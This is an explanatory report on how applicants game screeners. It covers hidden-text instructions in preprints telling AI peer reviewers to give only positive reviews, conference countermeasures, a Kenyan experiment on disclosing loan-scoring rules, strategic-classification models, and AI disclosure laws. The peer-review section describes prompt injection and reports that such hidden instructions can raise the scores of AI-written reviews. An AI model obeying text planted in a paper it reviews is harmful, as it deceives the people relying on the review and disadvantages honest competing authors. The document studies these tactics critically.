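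### NIH's limit on applications

In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. The same notice, NOT-OD-25-132, limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, including new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions.

The two rules address different advantages. A good writing tool can help a scientist write better proposals and many more of them. The limit removes most of the advantage of submitting more, and NIH can enforce it by counting proposals. NIH doesn't need to know who used AI, so it can't mistake an honest writer for a dishonest one.

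The rule on originality is much harder to enforce. A detector might find AI phrasing in a proposal whose ideas are entirely the scientist's own, and miss an AI-generated idea that she wrote up herself. NSF has taken a milder approach, holding investigators responsible for accuracy and originality and encouraging them to disclose their use of AI.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

The clearest attempts to game AI readers of academic work have come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints, papers made public before peer review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported 18 such papers on the same preprint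 site and none on four others.

That count is a minimum because an author could include the instruction in the copy sent to reviewers and remove it before making the paper public. Several of the instructions were nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from each other. As with hidden text in résumés, knowledge of the tactic seems to spread through personal contacts and online communities, in this case mainly among computer scientists.

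The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One, from KAIST in South Korea, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference, according to TechRound. Another, from Waseda University in Japan, defended it as a response to "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their reading.

The complaint about reviewers has some merit, since many journals and conferences forbid them to use AI. But Lin points out that an author who only wanted to catch a reviewer could have used an instruction that exposed the AI without asking for praise. All the instructions Lin found favoured the author. The defence also does not account for the other authors competing for acceptance.

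Experiments cited by Lin show that hidden instructions can substantially raise the scores in AI-written reviews. In Lin's own test, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. There is no evidence that they changed the decision on any of the 18 papers. Changing a decision would have required a reviewer who used AI, a model that followed the instruction, and a paper close enough to the cutoff for one review to matter.

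### How conferences responded

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden instructions in a handful of papers it had already accepted for 2025. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers called hiding such instructions scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the conference was only about a week away.

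ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets stricter rules for 2026. One hidden instruction can lead the conference to reject every paper by the same authors, including authors who didn't know about it. Co-authors therefore have a good reason to check each other's files, and a student could lose a year's work because of something a senior colleague did.

ICML also used hidden text itself, to catch reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid text in every submitted paper so that a review written by an LLM would probably contain a recognisable trace. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. The conference then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

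This shows that some reviewers let AI write their reviews even after promising not to, so an author's hidden instruction could reach a model. The true share is probably higher than 1%, because the method mostly catches people who paste in a whole paper and copy the output. The figures don't show whether any author benefited from a hidden instruction.

Some conferences prefer AI use to be open. The International Conference on Learning Representations requires authors and reviewers to disclose it, and says it will reject papers that use AI extensively without disclosure. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has, since its 2026 meeting, given every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, so there is less to gain by gaming it, but a favourable summary could still influence the people who decide.

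Traps for reviewers can also harm innocent authors. In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS put hidden markers in the papers it sent to reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found one and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He reversed his decision after finding a marker in a second paper and reading about the practice online. The organisers say they tell any reviewer who contacts them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who noticed only one marker and never asked could have rejected a paper over a marker its authors had not added.

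## Publishing or hiding the criteria: a loan-scoring experiment and models of secrecy

Anyone who runs a screener has to decide how much to tell applicants about it. Governments and companies often say they must keep their scoring secret to prevent gaming, and NYU Law's *Inner Workings* gives tax audits, credit risk and life insurance as examples. But a secret rule may favour the few who find out what it is. The best evidence on this choice comes from a lending experiment in Kenya that compared scoring rules people could see with rules they couldn't.

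### A loan app that made no loans

Digital lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that record how customers use their phones and turn the records into a credit score. At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Some borrowers learn what raises their score. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a day and vanished, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025).

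The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on the app's predictions about them. A typical offer was up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and number of friends. The researchers already had the true answers from a survey and early phone records, so they could measure how far each payment was from the correct amount.

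In some weeks, participants received a flat payment so that the researchers could observe how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour. In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant an ordinary scoring rule or one designed to withstand gaming. They told some participants only the target and the reward, and gave others the formula as well, with a calculator that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn.

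### What it costs to change a habit

The weeks with a single incentive measured how hard each behaviour is to change. Suppose the app pays β cents for each extra text, and changing the number of texts by d costs a person ½cd² in trouble and money. She gains most from

d = β / c

extra texts. A low c therefore means that a small reward produces a big change. By randomly varying β and observing d, the researchers could estimate c.

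For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so the same payment per call would lead to only two more calls a week. Calls received were even harder to change, because they depend on other people. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were also harder to change than simple counts.

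People also differed in their ability to game, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than the rest, but self-described skill did not explain most of the variation.

### A rule that expects gaming

An ordinary rule assumes that people will go on behaving as they did before anyone paid them. If y is the right payment and x is a person's normal behaviour, the ordinary rule chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of

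(y − α − βx)²

The robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where β/c is the change in behaviour that the rule itself will cause. With several behaviours, each has its own weight and cost.

Gaming raises a person's payment by β × β/c. As with the cutoff in the two-group model, the payer can fully correct for this by lowering α only if c is the same for everyone.

The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could understand it. These are the two rules for income, in cents per action:

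| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Cost of changing it (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | not used | 0.037 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | not used | −0.121 | 0.057 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and hardly changes the weight on calls. It keeps some behaviours that are easy to change. When the researchers simulated an ordinary rule that used only the behaviours hardest to change, sometimes none of them predicted the target.

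### What disclosure did to accuracy

The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) for payments that averaged between $3 and $4. The last row comes from the online appendix that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) posted in August 2026.

| | Ordinary, secret | Ordinary, disclosed | Robust, secret | Robust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 3.78 | 4.64 | 3.71 | 4.13 |
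| Income only | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| All targets, only people never paid to change the behaviours in the rule | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.41 | 4.11 |

Across all targets, disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. This second figure is the researchers' estimate of how much transparency increases error. Its standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The robust rule was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one when both were secret, so disclosure raised error by about 11% compared with the best secret rule.

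In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated the two losses at 23% and 8%. That version covered three targets and far fewer weeks of data, so its close agreement with the later results is mildly reassuring.

The last row of the table excludes participants who had earlier been paid to change the behaviours that a rule later used, because this might have taught them how to respond. Among the remaining participants, both rules did worse when secret than when disclosed. The figures for the secret rules are imprecise and the difference could be chance, but this result does not support the claim that secrecy protects accuracy.

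The choice of targets may have exaggerated the loss from transparency. Björkegren and colleagues favoured targets for which the two rules differed noticeably, and acknowledge that these may be unusually sensitive to gaming. Several targets, such as the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week, were measures of phone use. For income, disclosure made no clear difference to either rule.

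However, the income rule gave people little reason to game it, since ten extra calls earned about six cents. When a lender uses a cutoff, one more point can decide whether someone gets a loan, so real borrowers near the cutoff might try much harder. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation. The experiment shows that a screener can reduce what it loses by publishing its criteria if it chooses them well, but a bank can't use the experiment's percentages to estimate its own losses.

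A lender could estimate how much disclosure would raise its error before publishing its rules. Using only data from the incentive weeks, the researchers' model predicted that disclosing the robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed. For the ordinary rules, it predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The model therefore seems better at identifying rules that are safe to disclose than at predicting how badly a weak rule will fail.

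### Testing the case for secrecy

The usual argument for secrecy is that disclosure enables people to game the screener, gaming makes its decisions less accurate, and secrecy prevents this. Each of these claims is true only in some cases.

Whether disclosure enables gaming depends on the criteria. An applicant who learns that a lender counts the age of her oldest bank account can't make the account older. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. In their analysis, the risk depends on how closely the criteria track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change the traits or behavior being measured, and whether those changes lead to wrong decisions.

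The number of texts a person sends does badly on all three, because it is a poor guide to income, anyone can change it, and changing it makes no one richer. A record of repaying loans on time does much better, since it is close to what a lender wants to know and hard to produce without repaying loans. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about gaming are overblown and that organisations can often disclose rules in ways that benefit society. That seems right for credit records, but it is less reassuring for cover letters, which an AI writing tool can alter in seconds.

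The second step, that gaming makes decisions less accurate, fails if everyone can game equally well. It can also fail if the people who are best at gaming are the ones the screener wants. For example, borrowers who are organised enough to study a lender's rules might also be more likely to repay. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming of this kind improves predictions, and the robust rule then puts more weight on behaviours that people can manipulate. This can be unfair even though it is more accurate, because an equally reliable borrower who never heard about the rule would lose out when other people's knowledge of it happened to predict repayment.

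The third step, that secrecy prevents gaming, has some support from Kenya. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant. Across all the secret rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when the rules were disclosed.

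But these participants had a week to respond to each offer. A lender's customers can experiment for months, as the man with the SIM cards did, and can pay for advice. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score used in the United States, keeps its exact formula secret, but Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Much of that advice may be useless, but its volume suggests that secrecy creates a market for tips. Enforcement can also reveal how a rule is applied, and the researchers cite a study of fish vendors in Chile who learned from more frequent inspections how to evade a ban on selling an endangered fish.

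A screener can also respond to gaming by changing its rule. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a contest in which people game algorithms for reasons ranging from selfish to altruistic, and designers make countermoves. A common countermove is to retrain a secret rule on recent data, but this can fail. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show this danger, people game the main criterion so heavily that retraining cuts its weight from 3.01 to almost zero. Once nobody has a reason to game it, the criterion becomes informative again and the next retraining restores its weight, a cycle that continues for a thousand rounds.

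The swings also hurt people who never game the rule. An honest applicant who is strong on the main criterion gets credit for it in one round and almost none in the next. In a simulation with the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

### A secret that one group knows

Secret criteria that only some applicants know may be the worst case for fairness. Take the earlier two-group example, in which skill is spread evenly from 0 to 10, an applicant needs 6 to be qualified, and there are places for 40% of applicants. This time, applicants in both groups can raise their scores by up to 2 points, and each point costs half the value of a place. The groups differ only in what they know about the rule.

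| Who knows how to add points | Cutoff that fills the places | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 40% | 40% | none |
| Only group A | 7 | 50% | 30% | 10% of A are unqualified but get in; 10% of B are qualified but rejected |
| Everybody | 8 | 40% | 40% | none |

If only group A knows the rule, a quarter of group B's qualified members lose their places to unqualified members of group A. Publishing the rule corrects every mistake, but qualified applicants must then spend, on average, a quarter of the value of a place on points that give the screener no information. Everyone is better off if the rule stays secret than if it is published, but group B is better off with publication than with a leak to group A.

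Publishing the criteria gives both groups the same knowledge, but not the same ability to act on it. Suppose each point is twice as hard for members of B to gain, so they can add only 1 point even when they know how. After publication, the cutoff that fills the places is 7.5, and the screener accepts 45% of A and 35% of B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

A lender with no fixed number of loans to make might not notice the leak at first. If it keeps its cutoff at 6, it approves 60% of group A, though a third of those approved are unqualified, and group B's qualified members still get their loans. If the lender responds to the resulting defaults by raising the cutoff to 8, it classifies everyone in group A correctly but rejects half of group B's qualified borrowers, who took no part in the gaming and knew nothing about it.

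The argument for publication is weaker when few people know the trick. If one applicant in a hundred could add 2 points, a cutoff of 6 would wrongly accept only about one applicant in 500. Making everyone else learn a useless trick to correct that would be wasteful. The screener should stop rewarding the trick if it can.

Björkegren and colleagues cite research on a real leak in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. There was also anecdotal evidence of people moving or hiding their assets. A household's chance of qualifying could then depend on its connections as well as its poverty.

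### Learning from peers and from bad tips

Most applicants learn about a secret rule from other people, so what they can learn depends on whom they know. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models this. In its model, members of each group work out the rule from what they can observe among their peers, then change whatever they think will raise their scores. The changes can be real improvements, such as paying off debt.

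A person can learn little this way about something that never varies among the people she knows. If none of her friends has had a mortgage, she can't learn from their scores how a mortgage counts. She can also draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a lender rewards repaid loans and penalises open ones, but her friends with many repaid loans also have many open ones. She may conclude that borrowing more would raise her score.

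The paper proves that some groups can become worse risks even when the screener chooses its rule to produce the most improvement overall and everyone responds sensibly to what they know. It also proves that the overlap between two groups' information limits the gap in their improvement. Tests on Taiwanese credit records and American census data supported the theory. This harm differs from losing a place to a rival, because a group with poor information may work hard at the wrong things and end up less creditworthy than before, so that a later refusal looks justified.

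Poor information can hurt the advantaged group more than the disadvantaged one. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares groups that receive an unreliable signal of the rule and differ in how hard it is for them to change. If people take the signal at face value, the gap between the groups can grow without limit as the signal gets worse, and the group that can change more easily can suffer more.

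A small calculation shows why. Suppose each unit of change is really worth 2 to an applicant, and making d units costs her ½d². Her best choice is 2 units, for a net gain of 2. Now suppose she gets a tip that is off by 3, putting the value at either 5 or −1. If she believes it is 5, she makes 5 units of change, which are worth 10 and cost 12.5. If she believes it is −1, she makes one unit of change in the wrong direction, which loses 2 and costs 0.5. Either way, she ends up 2.5 worse off than if she had changed nothing. An applicant whose costs are twice as high makes half the change and loses only 1.25.

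Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap stays within limits if people are Bayesian, meaning they combine each tip with their existing beliefs and give less weight to unreliable tips. So a well-off applicant who pays a bad consultant and believes every word may do worse than one who does nothing. Secrecy favours people who have good information, or at least enough experience to recognise bad information. Good information could come from a colleague who works in lending or a cousin who has just had a loan approved.

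### Tough rules that nobody knows about

If a screener makes its rule stricter to allow for gaming, keeping the rule secret can also lead to more mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) compares the number of mistakes when applicants know the rule with the number when they have to guess it, and calls the difference the "price of opacity."

In the example above, a cutoff of 8 classifies every applicant correctly if they all know how to add 2 points. If nobody knows, the same cutoff rejects the qualified applicants with skills between 6 and 8. They are half of the qualified applicants and 20% of the total, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. At a cutoff of 7, the price of opacity is zero because disclosure and secrecy each misclassify 10% of applicants. Disclosure accepts unqualified applicants with skills between 5 and 6, and secrecy rejects qualified applicants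 with skills between 6 and 7.

Secrecy affects the applicants whom the screener would accept if they knew the rule but will reject if they don't. Rejecting any unqualified applicants in this group corrects mistakes, but there can't be more of them than the total number of mistakes the rule makes when disclosed. If the group is more than twice that number, most of its members must be qualified, so secrecy creates more mistakes than it prevents. This happens at a cutoff of 8, where the group is 20% of applicants and the disclosed rule makes no mistakes. At 7, the group is again 20%, exactly twice the disclosed rule's error of 10%, and the two effects cancel out.

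The Kenyan results show no such penalty, since the robust rule did at least as well as the ordinary one when secret. This is probably because it mostly reduced the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, rather than setting a much higher threshold and relying on everyone to game the rule to reach it. An employer worried about AI-written applications might instead raise the threshold, by demanding a closer match to the advert than an honest applicant would naturally write. If the employer keeps this demand secret, it most disadvantages applicants who don't know they need to imitate the advert.

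### When openness helps the screener

Publishing a criterion can improve decisions if the people it is meant to select can meet it more easily than others can. Suppose 100 people apply for loans and 60 of them would repay. Without publishing its rule, the lender approves anyone with a six-month savings record, which 30 of the reliable applicants and 10 of the unreliable ones happen to have. The lender makes 40 mistakes, because it approves the 10 unreliable applicants and rejects the other 30 reliable ones.

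Now suppose the lender publishes the criterion. A loan is worth 3 to an applicant, and building the record costs a reliable person 1 and an unreliable person, who keeps needing the money, 5. All 60 reliable applicants now have a record, while the unreliable ones who lacked one don't build it. The lender makes only 10 mistakes. If the record cost everyone 1, all 100 applicants would have one, and the lender could not use it to tell them apart.

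Applicants don't necessarily share the lender's gain. If the lender can make only 40 loans, the 70 people with savings records must compete for them. If the lender draws lots among them, about 34 reliable people get loans, up from 30. Applicants as a group still receive 40 loans, but they have spent the equivalent of ten loans' value on savings records. That spending is a waste unless the savings are worth having for their own sake.

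The case for publishing a criterion is strongest when meeting it makes the applicant a better risk, as paying bills on time does. The Kenyan model leaves out such cases because it assumes that no change in behaviour benefits whoever pays out the money. For such criteria, it would therefore overestimate the loss from transparency.

A screener can publish only some of its criteria. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies screeners that release part of the truth about their rule to applicants who already have some idea of it, and finds that the best policy can lie between full secrecy and full disclosure. In the savings example, a lender that also counts texts could publish the savings criterion and stay silent about the texts. Reliable people would then know what evidence to produce, without the lender telling anyone how to game the other criterion.

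The paper leaves open what happens when groups begin with different ideas of the rule, the case that matters most for the access gap. A hint such as "we look at how you manage your account" might be enough for someone whose mother works in a bank but mean nothing to someone who has just opened an account. Partial disclosure could therefore widen the gap it was meant to narrow. The lender could reduce this risk by testing its explanation on people with little experience of credit to check that they know what to do. In Kenya, focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the researchers gave the rules in whole shillings, for example as an amount for every ten calls, and added the calculator.

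A screener would probably do best to publish criteria that applicants can meet only by being qualified or becoming so, and to give little weight to the rest. Keeping a weak criterion secret is a poor substitute, because it works only until somebody finds out. The law may also limit secrecy, since some lenders have to explain their refusals.

### Language models in lending

All of this evidence concerns formulas that use recorded facts. A traditional credit score uses debts and repayments, and a digital lender's score adds phone data. An applicant changes her score by changing what she does or by faking records of it. An LLM can also read what she writes, such as a business plan or an explanation of a missed payment, which is more like a cover letter than a credit record.

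There is little public evidence on LLMs that decide on loans in 2025 and 2026, and there seems to be no field experiment comparable to the one in Kenya. Results from older credit scoring do not show how often an LLM would misjudge borrowers or how easily borrowers could game it. The findings on résumés and letters are a better guide to how an LLM might treat free text, but a lender can check income and debts against bank records, which limits what persuasive writing can achieve.

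Borrowers can already ask a chatbot how to raise their scores under a secret conventional rule, as in the simulations by Xie, Rauch and Zhang. A lender that uses an LLM has no short list of weights to disclose. Even if it published its instructions to the model and the documents the model reads, applicants couldn't calculate their scores, but they could rehearse. An applicant who suspects that a lender uses a popular model can ask the same model to judge twenty drafts in an afternoon, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed months of real applications to learn one lender's rule. Her results may mislead her if the lender's instructions differ from hers. Publishing those instructions would make rehearsal more accurate for everyone, but it would most help people who had already thought of it. To avoid this, a lender could offer every applicant a practice assessment or keep free text out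 of the score.

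## What the law makes screeners disclose

The main American and European laws on AI screening make employers, universities or lenders disclose that they use software, their reasons for a refusal, or the results of a bias audit. None makes them publish their scoring formula. The last column of the table gives each rule's likely effect on applicants who don't know what the screener looks for (who could "catch up") and on those who want a higher score without better qualifications (who could "game" the screener).

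| Rule | Who must tell whom, and what | When | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers tell candidates that they use a screener and what it assesses, and publish a summary of a bias audit | 10 business days before use; audit at most a year old | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | Neither |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Employers give notice that they use AI | Left to state rules | In force since January 2026 | Neither |
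| Illinois, video interview act | Employers tell applicants how the AI works and what general characteristics it uses | Before the interview | In force since 2020 | Catch up a little |
| California, privacy regulations | Larger businesses explain their use of automated decisions, and on request the logic and outcome | Before use; after a request | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Catch up |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Organisations that use the technology give notice, then explain an adverse outcome | Before use; within 30 days of the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Catch up, for the next application |
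| US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders give refused applicants the main reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application | In force | Catch up |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations explain fully automated decisions to the people affected | On request, usually within a month | In force | Catch up; sometimes game |
| EU, AI Act | Employers, universities and lenders tell applicants that they use a high-risk system | When they use it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Neither |

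### Notices before the decision

Being told that software will read a résumé is most useful to applicants who already know how to write for software. The notice New York City requires must also list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but an employer can write "skills, experience and education", which the job advert already implies.

Many applicants may never see a notice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses it in a way the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

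Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a commercial site. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the city has since begun proactive investigations and issued its first real fines, but names no employer that paid one.

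The newer Illinois rule requires even less disclosure. Employers must notify "an employee" that they use AI for recruitment, hiring and other decisions, and the state's Department of Human Rights decides the timing and form of the notice. Under the older Illinois law on video interviews, employers must also explain what general types of characteristics the AI evaluates and get the applicant's consent.

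California's privacy regulations come closest to addressing gaming directly. A business must explain in its notice how the technology processes personal information to reach a decision, but it may leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its ability to resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions. An employer could reasonably use the second exception to withhold how it detects hidden text. The employer would have much more difficulty using it to conceal a preference for the advert's wording, because an applicant who rewords a true description of a skill isn't deceiving anyone. The regulations apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover an employer with genuine human review.

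### Reasons after a refusal

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the specific, principal reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender may send the reasons at once or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. It doesn't have to explain how each factor lowered the score.

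A reason such as "short credit history" helps an uninformed applicant but does little for a dishonest one, because a lender can check the history. Lenders have used credit scores for decades while having to disclose such reasons, which is some evidence that employers and universities could keep screening applicants under a similar rule. It is weak evidence for screening based on free text. If a lender's LLM marked an applicant down for her account of a missed payment, telling her so would encourage her to write a better account, with or without a chatbot, rather than to pay on time.

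Colorado will soon require explanations for decisions well beyond lending. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower law about automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Organisations must explain an adverse outcome in plain language within 30 days, and people gain rights to correct their data and ask for human review (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*). What the explanations must contain depends on rules from the state's attorney general, who published a draft in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Byte Back, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

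Explanations given after a decision are most useful to people who can try again. A borrower can pay off a debt and reapply, but by the time a job applicant learns why she was rejected, she has lost that job. She can use the explanation for her next application, and so can someone trying to game the screener. An applicant who sends fifty versions of a résumé to employers that use the same vendor would receive up to fifty hints about what the software rewards.

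The reasons given for a rejection also don't show whether the applicant lost the place to someone who gamed the screening. In the first section's example, Carla was qualified and lost her place because Finn had inserted false skills. The employer didn't know this, so it could only have told Carla that her score of 71 was too low and pointed to weaknesses in her résumé. She might then have studied for a certificate she didn't need.

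### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

Employers in most of the United States don't have to tell a rejected applicant why software scored her badly. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to change this using the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which regulates companies that compile or evaluate information about people and sell it as reports to lenders, landlords or employers. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, and she can dispute mistakes.

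The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* also relies on California's law on investigative reports. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and online tracking data to score applicants' "likelihood of success", according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. They need to show only that Eightfold compiled reports without following the required steps, not that the software is biased, and damages run from $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, as the National Law Review explains.

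Eightfold replies in a motion to dismiss that it sells software employers use internally, and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide themselves, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (April 2026). By then the case had moved from state court to a federal court in California. The federal consumer finance regulator issued a circular in 2024 that took a view closer to the plaintiffs', but withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

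If the plaintiffs won, many applicants would see for the first time how a screener had assessed them. Kistler complained that employers were "not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues", according to the National Law Review, quoting the New York Times. But the plaintiffs' theory is strongest when a vendor collects data beyond the résumé an applicant uploads. Eightfold's defence is most convincing for screeners that read only that résumé, which are also the easiest to game with hidden text or a good writing tool. Even a complete victory might therefore not apply to those screeners.

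### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

Under the EU's GDPR, an applicant subject to a fully automated decision with serious consequences can already ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

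The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides on access by weighing the company's interest against the applicant's. National law can't deny access automatically whenever a trade secret is involved.

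Explaining what would have changed a result can help applicants game the screening, depending on the criterion. "You would have passed with an income €200 higher" doesn't help an applicant cheat if the lender checks payslips, but someone told "You would have passed if your letter had mentioned budgeting" can just add a sentence about budgeting. With an LLM, the explanation may also be unreliable. The employer could add the sentence and score the letter again, but some screeners give the same text different scores at different times, so the employer would have to repeat the test many times to know whether the sentence mattered.

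The GDPR right has two limits. People have to ask for the information, so the right helps only those who know it exists. It also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, although the court narrowed this exception in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Under that judgment, a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an employer might not avoid the duty to disclose by having a recruiter approve whatever ranking the software produces.

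The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen applicants for jobs, education and credit. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for screening systems to 2 December 2027. The Act also creates a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was also postponed, so it is doubtful whether applicants can use it before December 2027.

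### How a gameable screener passes a bias audit

New York City's audits compare how a tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio, one group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to correct a low one. Auditors often refer to the federal four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

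Suppose a screener passes 60% of applicants who use a particular writing tool and 10% of equally qualified applicants who don't. The table shows what an audit by sex would find for different patterns of use. The last row applies the same pass rates to hidden text, which far fewer people use.

| Advantage | Men who use it | Women who use it | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
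| Writing tool | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Writing tool | 20% | 15% | 20% | 17.5% | 0.88 |
| Writing tool | 30% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 0.60 |
| Hidden text | 2% | 0% | 11% | 10% | 0.91 |

In the first row, the audit gives a perfect result although an applicant with the right tool is six times as likely to pass. An audit by race would give the same result if every racial group used the tool equally. In the last row, hidden text is as effective as the writing tool and only men use it, but the screener still scores above 0.8 because the tactic is rare. Only the third row would raise a warning, and the audit wouldn't show that a writing tool was the cause.

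New York City's audit method for tools that produce scores can miss a large gap between men's and women's chances of selection. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out a test that compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 20 places, half of each group scores above the median, and the top 20 contains ten men and ten women. Ten men who scored just above the median then use a tactic that lifts them to the top. They take ten places, and the other ten go to about five men and five women, so women's chances fall by about half. The audit's ratio is still 1 because the ten men were already above the median.

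### When an access gap could count as disparate impact

American law protects people from some practices that disadvantage a racial group or one sex, even unintentionally, which lawyers call disparate impact. It doesn't protect people for having a poor writing tool, but an access gap could lead to a legal claim if it tracked sex, race or national origin, for instance because applicants from some countries knew less about American screeners.

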